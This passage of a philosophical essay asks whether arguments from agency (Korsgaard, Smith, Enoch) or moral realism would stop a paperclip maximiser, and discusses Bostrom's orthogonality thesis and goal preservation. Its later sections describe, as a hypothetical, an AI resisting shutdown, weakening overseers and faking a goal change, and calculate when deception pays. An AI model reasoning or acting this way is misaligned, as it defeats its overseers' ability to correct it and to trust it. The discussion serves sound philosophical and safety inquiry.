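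Gewirth answers that an agent who denies that others ought to leave it alone must accept that they may interfere, which it cannot do while insisting that it must have its freedom. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams objects that making no rule against interference is not the same as making a rule that allows it. A farmer who needs dry weather, for example, neither forbids hail nor permits it. People, unlike hail, can respond to a claim of right, so the maximiser might find it useful to assert one, but it could do so without believing it. Deryck Beyleveld, one of Gewirth's defenders, answered dozens of objections in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). Still, nothing the maximiser accepts in the first three steps seems to force it to take the fourth.

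Only a thin norm remains, which is that every agent has reason to protect the conditions it needs in order to act. This gives the maximiser a reason to disarm the city.

### Korsgaard: from reflection to the value of humanity

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from our ability to question our desires. A dog that wants to chase a rabbit chases it, but a person who notices a desire can ask whether to act on it. To answer, she needs some view of who she is. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself, such as a mother, a doctor or somebody's friend. A doctor who wants to go home may decide to stay with a patient because the kind of doctor she thinks she is wouldn't leave.

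The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire, so it needs a reason to act on one.
2. It finds reasons by asking whether acting on a desire fits a practical identity that it values.
3. It can give up any particular identity, but it needs some identity or other, or it would have no reasons at all.
4. It needs one because it is a reflective agent, which Korsgaard calls its humanity. So if it treats any of its identities as a source of reasons, it must value its own humanity.
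5. Reasons are public, so the reasons that come from one agent's humanity are reasons for other agents too. **Concern for others enters here.**
6. So a reflective agent must value humanity in everyone.

"Humanity" here is not a biological term, and a machine that could reflect on its desires would have it.

Korsgaard accepts that if I value my own humanity, consistency forces me to grant only that yours matters to you as mine matters to me. To show that your humanity must matter to me too, she needs the claim that reasons are public, which she supports by comparing reasons with language. Wittgenstein argued that a word could not have a meaning that only one person could understand, because nothing would distinguish using it correctly from seeming to. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, are shared between people. She argues that if you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you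 would like it if someone did that to you, you cannot hear his words as mere noise, and in understanding them you acknowledge that he has given you a reason to stop.

Ben-Moshe (2023) reports the usual criticism that the comparison shows only that reasons are not essentially private, not that they are essentially public. A chess player has to understand why her opponent wants to move his bishop in order to defend her king, and she could discuss his reason with him afterwards. His reason is public in the sense that she can grasp it, but it isn't a reason for her to help him. Similarly, the maximiser can know that the city's inhabitants have reason to flee and use that knowledge to predict which roads they will take.

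The maximiser can also reject the argument earlier, at step 4. It might reflect on whether to keep making paperclips and decide that it should, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips. It values its capacity for reflection as a tool, as it values its furnaces, and would dismantle itself for the metal if that were the only way to make one more paperclip. Korsgaard thinks an agent's ends are valuable because the agent chose them, so anyone who values an end must value the chooser. But a curator who risks her life to carry a painting out of a burning museum need not think the painting is valuable because she values it, and the maximiser may think the same way about paperclips.

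Harman's contented killer raises a related problem. G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same volume, describes an idealised Mafioso who reflects on his code of strength and honour, endorses it, and so seems to have an obligation to kill. Korsgaard accepts that the obligation is in a sense real, but thinks the Mafioso would give up his code if he kept reflecting until he reached the value of humanity. Her answer depends on step 4, so it can't help to establish that step.

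Ben-Moshe defends a qualified version of Korsgaard's conclusion by drawing on Adam Smith, who based moral judgement on sentiment. This is a promising way to explain why most people find it hard to value themselves while dismissing everyone else. But if the step from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours depends on feeling for others, the moral conclusion does not bind an agent that lacks that feeling.

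### Smith: from being a good agent to helping and not interfering

Michael Smith's version begins with what makes an agent a good one of its kind, rather than with what an agent claims or values. He borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a goodness-fixing kind, which is a kind whose members can be ranked by a standard built into the kind. A parasite lives off a host, so a good parasite is one that does this successfully, and calling a tapeworm a good parasite is not moral praise. Agents can be ranked in the same way. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, and some agents do this better than others.

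Many animals count as agents for Smith, including kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks, because we have to mention their desires and beliefs to explain what they do. But he thinks that only some agents have normative reasons. An agent has them only if it can understand that it would be open to criticism for failing to act on them. Sharks and infants cannot understand this, whereas the maximiser presumably can. Smith's argument then runs as follows:

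1. "Agent" is a kind with its own standard of excellence.
2. The best agents robustly do what they have reason to do. They would do it in any circumstances they might face, and not by luck.
3. Of two theories of what agents have reason to do, if both are equally simple, the better one makes the best agents' success more robust.
4. If an agent's reasons depend only on a fully informed and coherent version of its own desires, its success is fragile.
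5. Success is more robust if all the best agents want everyone to have the capacities of an agent, want not to interfere with anyone's use of them, and count as faulty if they lack these desires. **Concern for others enters here.**
6. So every agent has reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else it wants.

In step 4, Smith argues against the Humean theory of reasons, but he starts by strengthening it. An agent may know what he has most reason to do and still feel more inclined to do something else, so the best agents need self-control. Smith shows that self-control need not be mysterious. An agent might pinch himself whenever he notices that he is being irrational, and the pain might be enough to make his strongest desire match what he has most reason to do.

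Even an agent with self-control faces two other obstacles. His later desires may conflict with his present ones, as when a young man who wants only adventure ruins the health he will need at sixty. Other agents may get in his way. The Humean can say that the best agents are those who happen not to face these obstacles, because their desires are compatible over time and because other agents share their aims, live too far away to matter, or are weak enough for them to dominate. Smith objects that such success is fragile, since slightly different circumstances would end it.

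On Smith's theory, an agent is open to criticism if it lacks the desires to help and not to interfere. If your neighbour loses his desire not to interfere with you, he still has a reason to leave you alone, and he can use self-control to act on it. On the Humean theory, he might have no such reason, so there would be nothing for self-control to correct. The desire not to interfere does not protect desires that an agent can satisfy only by interfering with others, so the inhabitants of the city could stop the maximiser without doing wrong.

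This gives Smith less convergence than he sought in 1994. The only desires that all ideal agents must share are the desires to help and not to interfere. He counts the reasons that come from these desires as moral and all others as non-moral.

The maximiser could try to reject step 5. Everyone's success may be more secure if everyone shows restraint, but the maximiser's own restraint protects the city, not itself. For its own security, it needs the city to show restraint, or enough power to do without that restraint. Gauthier's merchant with warships was in the same position. Smith can answer that he is comparing theories of what reasons agents have, not offering a bargain, and that such a theory has to cover all agents at once. If, on the best theory, every agent has reason not to interfere, the maximiser has that reason even if restraint means it makes fewer paperclips.

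The maximiser then has to reject step 3, the claim that robust success is a sign that a theory of reasons is correct. Consider a rival theory on which the best agents want only paperclips, and any agent that wants something else is faulty. These ideal agents would never have conflicting aims, and one who felt tempted by another project could use self-control to get back to work. They would apparently succeed as robustly as Smith's helpful agents do. Smith could reply that paperclips have nothing to do with agency, whereas helping and not interfering concern the capacities that make something an agent. That is a fair reason to prefer his theory, but it doesn't depend on robustness, and it doesn't explain why a good agent must care about everyone's capacities and not just its own.

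Smith says the comparison shows that his theory is better than the Humean one, not that it is the best available. Self-control alone would not change the maximiser's behaviour, because it brings an agent's actions into line with what the agent *believes* it has most reason to do, and a maximiser that rejects step 3 believes it has most reason to make paperclips.

### Bukoski's objections to Smith

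In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016), Bukoski objected to earlier versions of Smith's argument. In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman answers several of these objections but is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

Bukoski thinks Smith uses "ideal agent" to mean both an excellent example of an agent and the fully rational adviser whose desires determine what we have reason to do. Even if every excellent agent wanted to help people, the fully rational adviser might not. Lindeman replies that Smith requires the adviser to be fully informed so that it does not reach correct conclusions by luck. An adviser with no desire to protect its own powers of thought might damage them while pursuing something else, and would then also be relying on luck. So the adviser needs any desires that protect these powers. This is a good reply about an agent's own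 powers, but it extends to other people's powers only if the agent needs those too.

Another objection concerns Smith's assumption that a good agent preserves its own capacities. A good missile destroys itself when it hits its target, and Bukoski asks why a good agent should be different. Lindeman answers that a missile has a task it can complete, whereas an agent does not. Telling a joke ends with the punch line, but spending time with friends has no built-in end, and neither does realising one's deepest desires, such as caring for one's family or staying healthy. This seems true of people and of a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. It is less clearly true of a machine that wants exactly a million paperclips and nothing else, which seems to have a task it can complete, as the missile does.

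Bukoski also argues that Smith treats other people like an agent's future selves without explaining why the differences don't matter. Lindeman says Smith needs only two similarities: an agent can affect the capacities of both its future self and other people, and its own capacities depend on what its past self did and what other people do. Someone who harms a stranger may later need that stranger's help. Most strangers will never be in a position to help her, but a perfectly robust agent has to be ready for anything that *could* happen, and anyone could turn out to be the person she needs.

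But anyone could also turn out to be the person who stops the agent. For every possible situation in which the maximiser needs a certain engineer, there is another in which she switches it off. If the mere possibility of needing her requires the maximiser to protect her capacities, the mere possibility that she will thwart it seems to require it to weaken them. Lindeman's argument needs a reason to count only the first possibility, and an agent powerful enough to replace the engineer will not have one.

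In his 2024 paper, Smith responds briefly to Bukoski's complaint that the argument's conclusion is vague. He accepts that the argument says little about what counts as helping or interfering, or about how much these reasons weigh against the reason to do as one likes. Smith's *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism* describes a man hurrying to catch a train to see a play who meets someone struggling with parcels. He has a moral reason to help, but it may not outweigh his reason to see the play. The maximiser might likewise admit that it has some reason to spare the city but find that trillions of paperclips outweigh it.

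Smith proposes two ways to reduce the vagueness. People can agree on social rules that make the reasons more precise, or philosophers can return to reflective equilibrium but start from the reasons to help and not to interfere, rather than from their most confident moral opinions. Shinger and Shcanlon might be able to use the second method to decide whose premises to trust, but only if they have already accepted the argument for those reasons.

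### Enoch's shmagent

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), the philosopher David Enoch lets constitutivists define agency however they like and asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim they consider essential to agency, and is happy to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. In Korsgaard's later work, this aim is to constitute oneself as a unified agent, and for David Velleman, another leading constitutivist, it is to act in ways that make sense to oneself.

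Enoch compares agency with chess. Someone who isn't trying to checkmate her opponent isn't really playing, so the aim of checkmate determines which moves are correct. But a player has a reason to make the correct move only if she has some reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, she has a very good reason to stop playing, and the correct move is irrelevant to what she should do. Enoch argues that, likewise, someone has a reason to follow the norms of agency only if she already has a reason to be an agent, and that this further reason can't come from agency itself.

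Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that we can't step outside agency the way a chess player can step outside the game to ask whether it is worth playing. People join every game or institution as agents, and they are still agents when they consider whether to leave. Even asking whether it is worth being an agent is an exercise of agency, because asking for reasons and weighing them is what agents do. A creature with no interest in reasons could not make Enoch's objection, though it might recite the words as a parrot would.

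Enoch suggested that a person might take part in agency without accepting its aims as her own. Ferrero replies that this is possible in chess, where somebody forced to play at gunpoint can make the moves without adopting the game's aims. But pretending is itself an intentional action, he argues, so anyone who pretended to be an agent would already be one.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, argues that agency is not inescapable. People escape it whenever they fall asleep, and a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save his comrades escapes it permanently. Having to act in order to leave agency on purpose doesn't make it inescapable, just as having to do something in an office in order to leave it doesn't make the office inescapable.

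Silverstein builds on Velleman's point that the question "Why be an agent?" is ambiguous. If an agent asks it, perhaps when deciding whether to have a general anaesthetic, the norms of agency answer it. They may even recommend that she stop being an agent for a while. This does not undermine them, just as a country's laws would not lose their authority by advising someone to move abroad. If the question is about a shmagent, it has no answer, because something that cannot act for reasons has no reasons for action. Similarly, inventing the word "ractions" for what rocks do would not reveal reasons that apply to rocks.

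In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch replies that his critics treat the sceptic as an opponent they can defeat by showing that she can't hold her position consistently. But suppose a philosopher argues in a paper that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. She may be inconsistent, but other people who write papers still have to find out whether she is right. Similarly, the shmagent stands for a doubt that agents can have about themselves. Enoch adds that being unable to avoid something does not make it important. For example, a falling man can't stop falling, but this gives him no reason to fall.

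The point about falling is a good reply to anyone who tries to derive authority directly from inescapability, but Silverstein does not do this. He says that being a reason *just is* bearing the right relation to the aim of agency, as being water is being H2O. If so, the aim can give someone reasons even if she has no further reason to care about it. Enoch allows that an explanation of this sort is possible. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, also thinks that constitutivism could survive the discovery that we have no reason to be agents. The shmagency objection therefore does not refute constitutivism in general, but a constitutivist who identifies reasons with what serves a certain aim still has to argue for that identification.

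### Too thin to be moral, or too rich to bind everyone

The maximiser can be an agent rather than a shmagent, since it deliberates, makes plans, weighs considerations for and against them and may ask for reasons. So even if Ferrero and Silverstein are entirely right, the city may not be saved. Ferrero sets aside the question of whether substantive norms follow from agency, and Silverstein says that showing that the norms of agency settle our questions leaves open how they settle them. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argues that the essential features of agency are too thin to settle much.

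Velleman's theory, on which action aims at making sense to oneself, illustrates the difficulty. By that standard the paperclip maximiser acts very well, because everything it does makes sense as a way of producing paperclips. A person with mixed loyalties and half-forgotten promises is much harder to make sense of. Paakkunainen notes that Velleman's norm need not lead to a moral life, and Velleman claims only that it tends to favour morality in creatures like us.

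A constitutivist can define agency more demandingly, for example by saying that a being does not really act unless it treats other people's reasons as its own. Norms that followed from this definition would be moral, but the maximiser could accept that it isn't an agent in this sense and carry on as before. Silverstein thinks that a being without the essential features of agency would be more like a squirrel, which does things but not for reasons. It is hard to see a maximiser that manages a supply chain, hides its factory from inspectors and changes its plans when it hears a better argument this way. If we deny that it is an agent, we can no longer say that it has a reason to spare the city.

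Silverstein would say that this is a dispute about what action is, not an objection to constitutivism. That is fair, but whether the maximiser has moral reasons depends on how the dispute is resolved. A constitutivist must also use the same idea of agency throughout her argument, rather than a thin one to show that nobody can avoid being an agent and a richer one to derive morality.

*Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* considers whether anything could show that every constitutivist argument must either equivocate like this or yield only trivial norms. Elijah Millgram's pluralism about action, on which there are several kinds of action with no shared nature, might show this. Unless something does, a better argument could still succeed where existing ones fail, by finding something in agency that nobody has noticed.

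Even a norm that came with agency would have to compete with other standards. Schafer points out in *Constitutivism about Reasons* that each of us belongs to many kinds, and that many of these come with standards for what their members should do. The maximiser is an agent, but it is also a paperclip maximiser, and it does very well by the standard for paperclip maximisers. Smith answers that someone who asks what she can know by reflection alone soon discovers that she exists and that she is thinking about the question because she wants an answer, which makes her an agent. He concludes that agents are among the basic features of the world that any thinker can recognise, and not just one category among many. The maximiser could follow this reasoning and agree that it is an agent, but it would still need a reason to prefer the standard for good agents to the standard for good paperclip makers.

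*Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is Aristotelianism in new terms, because it judges a thing by the standards of its kind. If that is right, "human being" may be a more useful kind than "agent" for deriving morality. Humans are helpless as infants, depend on one another's promises and live badly without trust, so a human who cares about nobody plausibly lacks something humans need. Standards drawn from human life could include most of ordinary morality, but they would not apply to the maximiser, which was never an infant and does not need anyone's trust once its factories can run without people.

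## The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence with almost any final goal

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents can exist, whereas Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith tried to show what every agent has reason to do. Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. He adds, in guarded terms, that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ...".

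Bostrom qualifies the thesis with "more or less" because a very simple system has too little memory for a very complicated goal, and because a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds "in principle" because the thesis concerns logical possibility. It does not imply that engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it the goal they wanted.

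The researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His counterexamples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and an agent whose goal is so complicated that it needs twenty years to check what the goal is. He therefore limits the thesis to goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, that are of manageable complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

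Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The paperclip maximiser is intelligent to the extent that it foresees what its factories will do and finds good ways to obtain steel. Some philosophers think the word should mean more than this. Bostrom uses it this way because he wants to forecast what machines will do, and a machine that plans well can transform the world whether or not it meets a more demanding definition.

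### Doing without Hume

The thesis resembles Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act. If Hume was right, believing that killing people is wrong would not stop a machine from killing unless it also had a suitable desire. This would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to hold that belief and therefore stop. Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, but Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true without it.

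One reply to motivational internalism is that a strong enough desire could outweigh any motivation that a belief supplies. Suppose a paperclip maximiser believes that poisoning a city is wrong, and this belief gives it some inclination to stop. If it wants paperclips much more, it will carry on, just as a smoker who sincerely believes he should quit may light another cigarette. This answers internalists who claim only that moral judgement motivates to some degree, but not someone who thinks that moral knowledge would always override competing desires.

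Bostrom also suggests that a highly intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that motivate by themselves. Harman's challenge about the burning cat makes this more plausible, even for a machine that has read all of moral philosophy. If moral facts explain nothing, which Sturgeon denies, an agent can predict extremely well without any beliefs about them.

The last possibility is a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, so no theory of how beliefs and desires are related would apply to it. This is the least convincing of the three, because a system that searches for plans that lead to paperclips and then carries them out seems to have something that functions as a desire.

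### Intelligent but irrational

Bostrom deliberately wrote "intelligence" rather than "rationality", and he illustrates the difference with an example from Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he knows he will mind the agony as much as anyone when it comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling every painful operation for a Tuesday.

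Bostrom says much the same about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and act on, a machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still be an outstanding planner. The maximiser could therefore fit the thesis and still be irrational in a richer sense, such as Kant's or Smith's.

For the same reason, the thesis does not support Joyce's error theory. Joyce asked for an account of *correct* practical reasoning, and even if a capable maximiser existed, that would not show that it reasoned correctly.

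### Different claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four claims. Bostrom and Armstrong defend the most modest one, that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

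In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a weak thesis, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in at least one environment, from a strong thesis, which extends this to every environment. They accept the weak thesis but reject the strong one, because some environments give an intelligent agent a reason to change its goal.

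Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, uses "strong" for a different claim: an agent with a strange goal need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still eat and do research along the way. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problem and could be just as good at solving it. The claim would be false if such a machine needed a blind spot to stop it noticing that its goal was pointless, and the blind spot made it a worse planner.

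In a comment on the Arbital page about the orthogonality thesis, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says the thesis's supporters are too confident. He suggests that a powerful system might have to work constantly to keep its many internal processes serving one goal, while a system that only wanted to spread its own influence could save some of that effort. But he thinks that if some goals are inefficient, human values are more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips.

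Even if capable machines can have goals unrelated to morality, that is very weak evidence for the boldest claim, which is that they are *likely* to have such goals. The word "orthogonal" encourages people to read the thesis this way, because statisticians use it for uncorrelated variables. But a shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order, and nobody expects it to. Bostrom makes a separate claim about likelihood, which concerns engineering and needs its own evidence. He says that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

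*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published on LessWrong in 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that training, competition and self-modification would tend to produce one. It argues that the maximiser would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and that it might lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. The essay concedes that a maximiser might win early and then prevent any competition. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that agents would tend to pursue intelligence, not that they would reach moral conclusions.

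*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence cannot be separated from values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true of everything that has evolved so far, but it would count against the possibility of a maximiser only if intelligence could not arise without evolution.

### Armstrong's case against denying the thesis

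Armstrong begins with ideal agents such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that is as good as possible at obtaining reward. The description works for any reward signal, so AIXI can pursue any goal whose achievement we can measure. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong asks us to imagine an ideal agent with some goal G that must design a machine to pursue G in our world. If the agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible.

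Someone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that, for some goal G:

- no efficient machine with goal G could exist in the real world;
- a designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to build one;
- a human society that was determined to build one would still fail after a million years;
- a well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so;
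- no training by reward and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

Armstrong thinks these claims are extraordinarily strong. The claim about a society is especially hard to believe when G is immoral, because organised societies have pursued conquest and extermination very efficiently.

He then describes ways people might build such machines. Someone with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun does not make him less intelligent. Engineers could build a machine that works the same way, in which a simple component measures progress towards G and threatens to erase a capable planner that wants to survive. An opponent could object that the planner's own final goal is survival, not G, but the machine would still be dangerous to people in its way.

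Another design uses an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Engineers could connect it to a less capable machine that wants paperclips. That machine would query the oracle about the outcome of each of its options and choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together, the two would form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to say that nobody could build such an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of actions for its own purposes.

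Armstrong distinguishes two positions that his opponents might hold. "Convergence" is the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that there are large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have. Against convergence, he argues that designers with immoral goals would try to stop their machines' goals from drifting, and he asks why all their efforts should fail. Even if they did fail, accidents might make machines' goals more varied instead of more alike.

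This argument works well against the claim that every superintelligence *must* be moral, but few people need to defend anything so extreme. Armstrong admits that it has less force against incompleteness. It has no force against the view that capable machines would usually have decent goals, perhaps because most of the people who build them want that. Someone who holds this view can reject every item on Armstrong's list, because they can accept that a capable machine with bad goals is possible and still think it unlikely.

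In *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of his paper, Armstrong says the paper will have succeeded if it forces people who expect intelligent machines to be moral to argue for that view rather than assume it. He claims in the draft that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal. In the published version, he narrows "any goal" to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals" and says that his results do not prove the thesis for machines we could build.

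### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

A machine might start out with the goal of making paperclips and lose that goal as it became more intelligent. Bostrom thinks most agents would have a reason to prevent this, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. He calls this preservation of final goals "goal-content integrity."

Suppose the maximiser can rewrite its own goal. If it keeps its current goal, it expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips. If it adopts a moral goal, it expects to make only 1,000, because it will spare the city and close most of its factories. It has to compare these options by some standard, and when it chooses, its standard is still the number of paperclips, so it keeps its current goal.

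Now suppose it studies ethics and becomes increasingly confident that it morally ought to change. Let *m* be the probability it assigns to this. Changing would produce 1,000 paperclips whether or not morality requires it, so the expected score for changing is

*m* × 1,000 + (1 − *m*) × 1,000 = 1,000.

The result is the same for every value of *m*, including 1 (complete certainty about morality), because the maximiser's moral beliefs do not affect its count of paperclips. Dung makes the same point without numbers in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, but skill at moral reasoning may still rise with intelligence. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and have no motive to do what they recommend.

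An agent with good goals would protect them by the same reasoning. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he foresees that he would commit murders, and he does not want anyone to be murdered.

Arbital argues that this reasoning applies to goals but not to beliefs, even though a machine that believed the sky was green might likewise see a correction as a mistake. If the machine allows for some chance that it is wrong about the sky, it can expect to predict the world better by checking a sensor and believing the result. Better predictions help it make paperclips, so its goal gives it a reason to let evidence change its beliefs. It expects no similar benefit from letting anything change its final goal.

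Humans seem to change their final goals. In Bostrom's example, someone who does not particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who cares in this way. Dung adds that people do not revise basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that a machine's desire for paperclips might be equally basic. These replies are reasonable for an agent with one explicit final goal, but a machine whose goals were as vague and conflicting as ours might change them as we do.

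Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent must preserve its goals. They argue that means-end rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, so a paperclip maximiser that has abandoned its goal does not fail by making no paperclips. One could reply that the maximiser still wants paperclips when it decides to abandon the goal, and that the decision is very bad by that standard. Even if the argument is right about what rationality requires, a machine that always chooses the option with the most expected paperclips will keep its goal. And if rationality allows the maximiser to give up paperclips for morality, it also allows the maximiser to give them up for thumbtacks.

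### When changing the goal pays

Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change its final goals so that others will trust it, or because others care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if that part would rarely matter and would take a lot of memory to store.

In the cases that involve other agents, the maximiser could apparently keep its goal and just change its behaviour whenever that would produce more paperclips. Miller and colleagues answer with the example of a villain who has a scanner that reveals what you want. He threatens to kill you and destroy everything you value unless you change your goals, and good behaviour alone will not satisfy him. They conclude that an agent should change its goal if and only if it expects the change to serve its *current goal* better.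 Usually this means that other agents' treatment of it matters and that they can see at least part of what it wants.

The paper opens with a story in which programmers worry that their paperclip maximiser will become dangerous, and the maximiser worries that they will switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. It considers pretending to change its goal, but decides it would be too likely to get caught. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

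Whether the maximiser does better by really changing its goal or by pretending to depends on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects 400,000 paperclips if it really changes, 1,000,000 if it pretends successfully, and none if the programmers catch it pretending. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, pretending yields an expected (1 − *d*) × 1,000,000 paperclips, so really changing is better only if *d* is above 0.6. As the maximiser becomes better at deception, *d* falls, so greater intelligence can make a real change of goal less likely. Gauthier's argument had the same weakness, since a good enough liar had less reason to be trustworthy.

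Other changes an agent might make to its goals have nothing to do with morality. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents are like this, they will get nothing. A paperclip maximiser that expected to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the total number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

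A series of such changes can end badly by the agent's original standard. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a goal that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peacetime outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change looked like an improvement at the time.

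How much an agent changes its goals depends on its rivals. An agent far more powerful than any other has no need to change them. One with a few strong rivals will probably make some changes, and many equally powerful agents struggling to survive might converge on nearly the same goals. That convergence would count against the claim that any level of intelligence can be paired with any goal in every environment. But the agents would converge on whatever goals made their rivals treat them well, and those goals would protect a powerless city no better than Gauthier's bargain did.

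### Which views of morality fit the thesis

Armstrong says that a moral anti-realist, who denies that there are objective moral facts, might find the thesis too obvious to need defending. But anti-realism does not imply the thesis, because all highly intelligent agents might share some goal even if no moral claim were true. Hume's view of reason comes closer to implying it. The table compares several views with the modest version of the thesis, which claims only that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist.

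| View | Relation to the thesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reason alone cannot create or remove a final goal (Hume) | Implies it, if an agent can start with almost any goal | Better reasoning would never rule a goal out |
| An agent's reasons depend on its existing attitudes (Harman) | Compatible | Intelligent aliens may have no concern for human life |
| All moral claims are untrue (Joyce) | Compatible | The view is about moral claims, not about what intelligent agents want |
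| There are moral facts, but one can know them without being moved | Compatible | The maximiser can know the facts and not care |
| Sincere moral judgement always motivates to some degree | Compatible | The motivation may be too weak, or the maximiser's belief may not count as a moral judgement |
| Every agent has reason to act morally (Kant, Korsgaard, Smith) | Compatible | An intelligent agent may not do what it has reason to do |
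| Understanding what is right always makes an agent do it, and every sufficiently intelligent agent understands what is right | Conflicts | Beyond some level of intelligence, no agent could have paperclips as its only final goal |

According to Armstrong, A. Kornai treats Gewirth's argument as a worthwhile starting point for work on the morality of AI. If Gewirth is right, the maximiser contradicts itself when it claims rights for itself and denies them to the city. But this would refute the orthogonality thesis only if an intelligent agent always removed such contradictions and acted accordingly. Bostrom doubts that agents have any general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent with inconsistent degrees of belief may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but it has little to gain by correcting those beliefs if it never expects a bookmaker to offer it such bets. The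 maximiser could similarly ignore a contradiction about rights if resolving it would not produce more paperclips.

Arbital and Bostrom seem to disagree about the last row. Arbital says the thesis contradicts the view that knowing what is right must motivate any being that knows it. Bostrom says the thesis could still be true even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, because a brilliant planner might not fully understand them. The row needs both of its claims because someone who thinks understanding what is right always leads to action can still accept the thesis, unless they also think enough skill at planning guarantees that understanding.

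## Moral realism, and whether knowing what is right would move a capable agent

Moral realism conflicts with the orthogonality thesis only if every sufficiently intelligent agent would learn the moral truth and act on it. A realist who believes they all would needs to show that moral truths exist and that learning them would change what an agent does. Derek Parfit made one of the strongest cases that moral truths exist, but his account of them makes it harder to show that learning them would change an agent's behaviour.

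### Parfit on what matters

In *Normativity* (2006), Parfit retells a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for, and the guest agreed that people use it to express concern about something. Since the guest was concerned about several things, Hare persuaded him that he could not really mean what he had said, and the guest ate a hearty breakfast the next morning.

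Parfit thinks Hare overlooked that "matters" can mean "is worth caring about". Hare's guest may have wondered whether anything matters in that sense, and telling him that he does care about things doesn't answer his question. On Parfit's view, to call suffering bad is to say that we have reason to prevent or relieve it if we can. Hare could see no difference between a world with objective values and one without them, provided people cared about the same things in both. Parfit replies that we cannot coherently imagine both worlds, because if suffering is bad, it is bad in every possible world, just as 5 + 3 is always 8.

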